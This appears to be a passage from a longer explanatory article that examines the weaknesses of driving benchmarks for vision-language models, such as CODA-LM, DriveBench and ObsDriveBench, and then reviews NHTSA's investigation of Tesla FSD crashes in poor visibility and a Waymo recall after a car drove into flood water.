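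CODA-VLM learned some knowledge of objects. In one published example, GPT-4V calls a bollard a traffic cone and LLaVA1.5-13B calls it a crosswalk, while CODA-VLM identifies it correctly. CODA-VLM also learned how the references are written. Many of them open with a definition of the object, and its answer begins the same way: "A bollard is a sturdy, short, vertical post." For boxed objects, the judge is instructed to rate how similar and relevant the answer is to the reference, so matching the style probably helps. The scores can't show how much of CODA-VLM's 21-point lead over GPT-4V comes from style.

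### Drawing the box on the image

There are two ways to tell a model which object to describe. One is to draw a red rectangle on the image, and the other is to give the rectangle's coordinates in the question. Chen and colleagues compared them:

| Model | Coordinates | Red rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| LLaVA1.5-13B | 18.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4V | 12.9 | 56.3 |

When given an object's coordinates instead of a rectangle, GPT-4V averaged 1.3 out of 10. It was probably describing the wrong part of the image, since the change of format doesn't affect its ability to recognize cones and bollards. A low score on this task can therefore mean that the model couldn't find the object, even if it would have recognized it.

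The rectangle also shows the model where the object is, and locating objects was the hardest part of the job for detectors. In CODA-LM an annotator has already done this, but in a car other software would have to. The best detector in the 2022 tests missed more than three quarters of CODA's corner cases, even at a lenient threshold.

In the other two tasks, the model has to find the objects itself. CODA-VLM's score for scene description is 22.6 points below its score for boxed objects, but the judge grades the two tasks by different rules, so the difference doesn't measure missed objects. Scene descriptions also cover ordinary traffic, so a model can earn points for describing a black SUV and a red light while missing the stroller.

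### How often the judge agrees with people

To check GPT-4's judgments, Chen and colleagues sampled 50 test items and picked two models' answers for each. People and GPT-4 then chose the better answer or called a tie. The published agreement rates of 83.7%, 85.7% and 89.8% match 41, 42 and 44 out of 49, so one item was probably dropped.

For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ comparisons, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

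$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Task | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description | 41 of 49 | 71% to 91% |
| Boxed objects | 42 of 49 | 73% to 93% |
| Advice | 44 of 49 | 78% to 96% |

The judge's verdicts could therefore differ from people's in more than a quarter of comparisons on the first two tasks, or in fewer than a tenth.

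Chen and colleagues also conclude that text-only GPT-4 is a much better judge than GPT-4V. When GPT-4V had the image but no reference, it agreed with people in 34 to 37 of 49 comparisons. When it had both, it agreed in 39, 39 and 43 of the 49, which is one to three fewer than GPT-4. The reference clearly helps, but the sample is too small to show that leaving out the image also helps.

Many of the comparisons were probably easy as well, because the pairs came at random from models of very different quality, such as GPT-4V and the much weaker MiniGPT-v2. GPT-4 may agree with people less often on closer pairs, such as GPT-4V and CODA-VLM, which are only 2.5 points apart on scene description.

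### GPT-4V's advantage on its own drafts

Chen and colleagues scored GPT-4V against reference answers that it had drafted and people had corrected. If GPT-4V tends to mention the same objects in the same order each time, its answers will resemble the references despite the corrections. The judge is a model from the same family and may score answers in that family's style higher.

The scores fit this explanation. GPT-4V leads on scene description and advice, but two much smaller models beat it on boxed objects, where it was given class names when drafting the references but not during the test. GPT-4V was also one of the strongest models of its time, however, so it may lead because its answers were better. References that people wrote without a draft would settle the question, but CODA-LM doesn't have any.

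### The W-CODA challenge

The CODA team ran a challenge on CODA-LM for W-CODA, a workshop at ECCV 2024. According to *ECCV 2024 W-CODA*, 56 teams registered and made 116 submissions, and the winner scored 13.36% higher than CODA-VLM, averaging 72.1 across the three tasks compared with 63.6.

*RAC3* lists the top three entries alongside other methods:

| Method | Approach | Scene description | Boxed objects | Advice | Average |
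|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-VLM | Training | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| NexusAD (third) | Training and retrieval | 57.6 | 84.3 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| OpenDriver (second) | Training and retrieval | 54.4 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| FNN | GPT-4 with prompting only | 59.0 | 84.4 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| llmforad (first) | Trained LLaVA-NeXT with GPT-4 | 58.7 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| *RAC3* | Retrieval and prompting | 64.3 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 |

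The most informative result is from FNN, which used GPT-4 without training it on CODA-LM and scored 84.4 on boxed objects, compared with GPT-4V's 56.3 in the original study. Better prompts, perhaps with a newer version of the model, were enough to beat CODA-VLM, so GPT-4V's low earlier score is poor evidence that it couldn't recognize the objects. The prompts may also have made the model's answers more like the reference answers, which would raise the score without improving recognition.

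### Retrieving a similar case

*RAC3* gives the model an example to follow. It converts an image into a list of 256 numbers, searches a database for the most similar corner case, and shows the model that case's image and reference text. The model compares the two scenes step by step before it answers. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 47.9 to 74.5 without changing its weights.

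The examples come from CODA-LM, so the method still depends on CODA's labels. It uses the training set as its database for whole scenes and the validation set to train the search. Its database for boxed objects has 20,414 entries. CODA-LM has 21,537 boxed objects in total, about 2.2 per image, so that database must also include most of the validation set.

A small experiment in Shanghai tested the method on new cases. In one, a red cross over a lane marked it as closed, but the model interpreted it as a signal for the whole road to stop. The database had no similar scene. After someone corrected the description and added it to the database, the model correctly interpreted a second scene with the same kind of signal. This worked for 8 of 10 such pairs. Correcting a mistake this way takes little effort, but the car still gets the first case wrong, and a person has to notice the error.

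Response time is another obstacle. The search takes 7 milliseconds, but the model takes 6.3 seconds to write its advice and 14.4 seconds to describe the scene. At 50 km/h, a car travels 87 metres in 6.3 seconds.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Towards Safe Mobility*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten models of up to 8 billion parameters on CODA-LM. The table gives the scores for four of them, converted to the 100-point scale. UniVLT is the team's own model.

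| Model | Further training on CODA-LM | Scene description | Boxed objects | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 43.7 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 45.4 | 69.2 | 60.8 |
| UniVLT-7B | Yes | 51.8 | 72.5 | 56.2 |
| RoboTron-Drive-8B | Yes | 51.5 | 76.6 | 56.8 |

General models have closed much of the gap with models trained on CODA-LM. In 2024, CODA-VLM scored 20 points higher on boxed objects than the best model of its size that was not trained on CODA-LM. Here RoboTron-Drive leads Qwen3-VL-4B by only 7 points, although Qwen3-VL-4B is half its size. On driving advice, Qwen3-VL-4B beats both of the models trained on CODA-LM. Scene description has improved much less, and none of the ten models reaches the 57.5 that GPT-4V scored in 2024.

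However, such comparisons between papers are unreliable. On boxed objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 50.7 in Huang and colleagues' study and 51.3 in *RAC3*, but 67.9 in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026). Differences in the prompt, the way of marking the object or the version of the judge could all contribute. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* reports that its own method, which refines the visual features of the unchanged model and adds text hints, raises the score from 67.9 to 75.4. The 17-point spread between papers is more than twice that improvement.

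How models compare also depends on the task. *MPDrive* (2025), which uses visual markers as prompts, scores about the same as CODA-VLM on boxed vehicles (79.5) and advice (58.2), but 13 points lower on scene description (41.8).

### Degrading or removing the image

Much driving advice, such as "Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and be ready to stop", is right in most scenes, so a model could give it without seeing the image. Chen and colleagues report no scores with the image removed, so it is unclear how much of an advice score a model could get from general knowledge of driving alone.

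DriveBench tests this directly, on a different set of driving images. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used it to test 12 models on 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. They asked the questions in 17 settings: with the clean image, with 15 artificial corruptions, and with text only. The corruptions include darkness, fog, rain, snow, motion blur, water on the lens and camera failure.

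The models often made up convincing answers. Xie and colleagues found that unbalanced datasets and weak scoring had hidden this problem. If 90% of the cars in a test are driving straight ahead, a model that always answers "going ahead" scores 90%, even if the images are black. The models could recognize that an image was corrupted, but they mentioned it only when asked.

Yan and colleagues give DriveBench scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the percentage of correct answers:

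| Image | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.8 | 35.4 | 46.2 | 60.5 |
| Dark | 36.2 | 33.4 | 40.4 | 60.5 |
| Fog | 41.5 | 34.5 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| Rain | 40.1 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Snow | 41.9 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 59.4 |

Fog lowers the perception score by only 1.3 points. A drop that small would suggest robustness in a detector, but in a vision-language model it could equally mean that many of the answers never depended on the image. The prediction scores, which rise slightly in rain and snow, are consistent with the second explanation. Testing the same model without the images would help to distinguish the two.

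*CoVLM-Bench* (2026) includes such a control. Its 2,861 questions are about pairs of images, one from a car and one from a roadside camera. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51.1% with both images and 17.8% with blank ones, so its answers depend heavily on what the images show. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 23.4% with the images and 24.4% without them. Qwen3-VL-32B's result has the same weakness as GPT-4V's on CODA-LM, because Qwen3-VL-32B also helped to draft the benchmark's annotations.

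### ObsDriveBench: questions about real bad weather

DriveBench's weather is artificial, but the K-Radar scenes in ObsDriveBench include real fog, rain, sleet and snow. The test uses about 1,300 frames. Each question comes with the camera image and overhead pictures drawn from lidar and radar data. All questions are multiple choice, so there is no free text to grade. Language models wrote the questions, and people checked them against K-Radar's object boxes and the car's recorded path.

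The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five kinds of question. The first kind is about whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all.

| Model | Observability | Most reliable sensor | Source of risk | Cautious action | Safe trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 19.4 | 53.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.5 | 27.7 | 68.3 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
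| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.2 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.3 | 34.3 | 55.1 | 94.7 | 52.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 99.6 | 42.5 |

GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B do only slightly better than chance on the first question, since random guesses among three levels of observability would be right about a third of the time.

The scores for cautious action are close to perfect, but they are weak evidence of good perception. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, does far worse than chance on observability and still picks the right action 99.6% of the time. A model that always chose the most careful option would probably score as well, even though braking for everything is hazardous on a real road.

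Gemini-3.1-Pro scores highest among the existing models on most kinds of question. It also refined the questions, which may have helped it, but helping to write them doesn't guarantee a good score. InternVL3-38B wrote some of the first drafts and averaged only 47.4% on the spatial questions, compared with Gemini's 88.0%.

Yan and colleagues report that most models do best in normal weather, but their figures for the observability question don't support this. Only 4 of the 11 existing models score highest in normal weather on that question, and one of those four has exactly the same weather scores as another model, which looks like a copying error. GPT-5 scores 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet. The images for each weather condition come from different drives with different objects, so the questions may be easier in sleet. Unlike ACDC, the benchmark has no matched clear scenes to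 check this.

Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on K-Radar questions of the same kinds. Training on normal weather alone raised its score for judging trajectories from 52.2% to 98.1%, and further training on bad weather raised it to 99.0%. Because normal-weather examples produced nearly all of the gain, weather was not the main cause of the original model's trouble with these questions. On DriveBench, the fully trained model beat the original in all 20 combinations of task and image condition, but by only about one point on average.

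## Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust: the US federal investigation

Nearly all the losses measured so far come from test sets and simulators. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla crashes on public roads in which poor visibility may have impaired the cars' cameras. The cars were running Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

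NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y hit the pedestrian, and the other three crashes involved Model 3s.

NHTSA upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest the safety problem may be real and significant. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

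| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Latest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Suspected failure | FSD reacts wrongly to poor visibility | FSD doesn't detect that its vision has degraded, or doesn't warn the driver properly |

The 2026 findings come from two NHTSA documents with the same title and date, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One closed the first stage of the investigation, and the other is the summary that opened the second stage.

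The investigation covers only part of what makes driving images hard to interpret. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear", and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may clear darkness. The investigation therefore mostly excludes night, the worst condition for cameras in ACDC.

### Missing the object and missing the blindness

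FSD has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. At that time, Tesla also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to alert the driver when the cameras can't see well enough.

Without a function that detects poor images, the software can find no vehicle ahead both when the road is empty and when the camera is facing a low sun. The software can miss an object, and it can separately fail to notice that its images are too poor to rely on. If it misses an object but warns early enough, an attentive driver may still avoid a crash. If both failures happen together, the car keeps its speed and doesn't warn the driver to take over.

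NHTSA's suspicion shifted from the first failure towards the second, as the last row of the table shows. Tesla could in principle fix the defect NHTSA now alleges by warning drivers sooner, without improving FSD's vision in fog. Better vision would reduce the need for warnings but wouldn't make them more reliable.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about two versions of the function, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the threshold for a warning, and counts of correct and false warnings. Both versions are therefore probably classifiers trained on labelled recordings.

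The threshold is hard to set because degraded vision is rare. Suppose the cameras are badly degraded in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. The function detects 95% of those minutes and gives a false warning in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are correct. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold would remove many false warnings but also some correct ones.

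NHTSA addresses this trade-off in its letter, asking about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether real problems went unnoticed more often afterwards. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A yellow, silent alert would be a natural response to frequent false warnings, but it is also easier to overlook.

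Mild degradation is probably the hardest to notice, as thin fog was for the image-level module of Schmidt and colleagues.

### What the nine crashes had in common

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The finding about vehicles ahead may not apply to all nine crashes, since the car in the fatal one hit a pedestrian.

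The warning time a driver needs depends on speed. On a dry road, a car travelling at 100 km/h takes about 83 metres to stop, a distance it covers in three seconds at that speed. The alert must therefore come at least three seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle for the driver to stop in time, and earlier if the driver is looking elsewhere. In fog or glare, the driver may also need time to find the obstacle.

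The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this "a failing grade". Affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, so three is best read as an upper estimate of the crashes the update would have prevented. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate how much the update would help in general, and they aren't a random sample of drives in poor visibility.

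In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency said its concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

Tesla also described a more direct remedy for glare on an earnings call in April 2025, when it said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the resulting degradation. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary processing discards, but they can't restore detail in saturated pixels or contrast lost to fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, and asked which cars and software versions use the method and whether it would have helped in each crash.

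### Nine crashes and an unknown number of miles

The nine crashes show that the warning function can fail on real roads, and that it has failed more than once. They don't show how often. A crash rate is

$$r = \frac{k}{M}$$

where $k$ is the number of crashes and $M$ is the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. If that distance was 10 million miles, nine crashes make 0.9 per million miles. If it was a billion, they make 0.009. The 3.2 million vehicles can't replace $M$, because that figure includes every car that has ever had FSD active, however little its owner used it and whatever the weather.

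Even if the distance were known, the estimate of $r$ would be imprecise. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a count of nine gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 17 for the expected number. $r$ would also mean little without a comparison, such as the rate for human drivers in the same fog or for FSD in clear air.

NHTSA has asked for mileage twice. In its 2026 letter, it asked for monthly totals since July 2024 for each model and driving mode, including FSD and manual driving. It didn't ask for them to be broken down by weather or visibility, so these totals alone wouldn't give $M$ either.

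The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Also, if the software doesn't detect that glare has blinded a camera, the car's own record may not show that visibility was poor. The 2024 letter covered conditions that the vehicle had detected or that consumers had alleged. The 2026 letter adds conditions identified in an assessment after the crash, which should catch some of these cases. It also shortens the period in which FSD must have been active from 30 seconds before the crash to 15, so it excludes a crash if the driver took control 20 seconds beforehand.

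More cases may follow. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). In March 2026, it asked for data on eight, according to a later Tesla request with the same title. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it listed six recent incidents as "potentially related".

Nobody can calculate the warning function's success rate from these crashes either, because there is usually no crash to report when FSD warns in time and the driver takes over. The same nine failures could come from a function that worked in 99% of foggy drives or one that worked in 50%.

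### The dispute over radar

In private messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of the news site Electrek, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk explained why the company uses cameras alone. Lambert quotes the messages in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. He argued that ordinary radar made perception worse: "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise." He therefore thought cameras alone were more likely to be safe than cameras with the radar then available.

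Lambert replied that high-definition radars already existed, and says Musk didn't answer this point. Lambert now describes these radars as widely available. He also cites reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Jalopnik puts the criticism more bluntly, writing that glare, fog and dust leave a camera-only car "essentially blind".

Research gives some support to both sides. An extra sensor can make perception worse, as Musk says. In Seeing Through Fog, the late-fusion detector did worse in dense fog than the camera alone. But the failure there came mainly from lidar, and a better method of combining the same sensors outperformed the camera. Musk's objection therefore applies to particular radars and ways of combining sensors. Radar has also improved since then, and the one used for K-Radar measures height. "Essentially blind"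 overstates the effect of fog in general, because nearby objects keep much of their contrast.

Radar could also help with the second failure. FSD has to assess the quality of its camera images using only those same images. A radar echo from a place where the camera shows nothing would be independent evidence that the camera had missed something, though a false echo would look the same. Radar would help only if it were accurate enough for the software to rely on it over the camera, and Musk and Lambert disagree about whether it is.

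During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document on the subject titled "Radar Saves Us". In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and technical reports behind the document, which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Electrek concludes from the title that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but it is unconfirmed, and the title doesn't indicate which radar or which conditions Tesla examined.

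Tesla's public claims have been less cautious than Musk's private ones. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 statements, including Tesla's that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions and Musk's that it can operate in all conditions. The agency asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. This matters for the crashes because NHTSA suspects that the drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

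### The case in December 2026

The investigation still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no recall. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us". The original deadline still applied to the mileage figures and the maximum distances at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would measure the first failure directly.

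Outsiders may never read most of these answers. Land Line counted 55 documents in the public file around the time of the upgrade and found that nearly all were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one Tesla response has no public version because the company claimed that all of it was confidential. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge, in a case brought by The Washington Post, ruled that Tesla's software versions and crash narratives are confidential. Without the versions and narratives, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can compare crashes before and after an update.

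*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three newer deadly US crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, was reportedly active. It is also difficult to find out whether poor visibility played a part in these crashes, because records are redacted and an active system doesn't show that it did.

Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and planned a wider release for December, according to *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. This version has a new image encoder trained on millions of internet videos, and Tesla says it is better at detecting deep water and objects on the road, and at adapting to bad weather. Large pretrained encoders raised scores on ACDC, so some improvement is plausible. Tesla claims that drivers have to intervene 25 times less often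 in safety-critical situations, but hasn't explained how it calculated this. A count of interventions would also miss any case in which neither the software nor the driver noticed the danger. The update monitors driver attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles, which makes timely warnings more important there.

### Waymo and the flooded road

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. They have no driver to warn, so when the weather is too bad, the company has to keep them off certain roads or suspend the service. In 2026 it recalled its software because a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road (NHTSA, 2026).

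On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Next Web (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. The sensors had picked up the hazard but the software made the wrong decision about it, which makes this different from both failures in the Tesla case. Another sensor wouldn't necessarily have changed the decision.

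Waymo tightened its restrictions the same day for times and places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio and changed how it operates in intense rain, Transport Topics (2026) reports. Four days after the incident, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

The speed of that decision is hard to compare with the Tesla case because Waymo runs its own fleet, has records of every trip, and could restrict all the cars at once without asking owners. It could identify the problem from a single incident. But its first remedy only tightened weather limits and updated maps. According to NHTSA, a permanent remedy was still under development when the agency acknowledged the recall in May.
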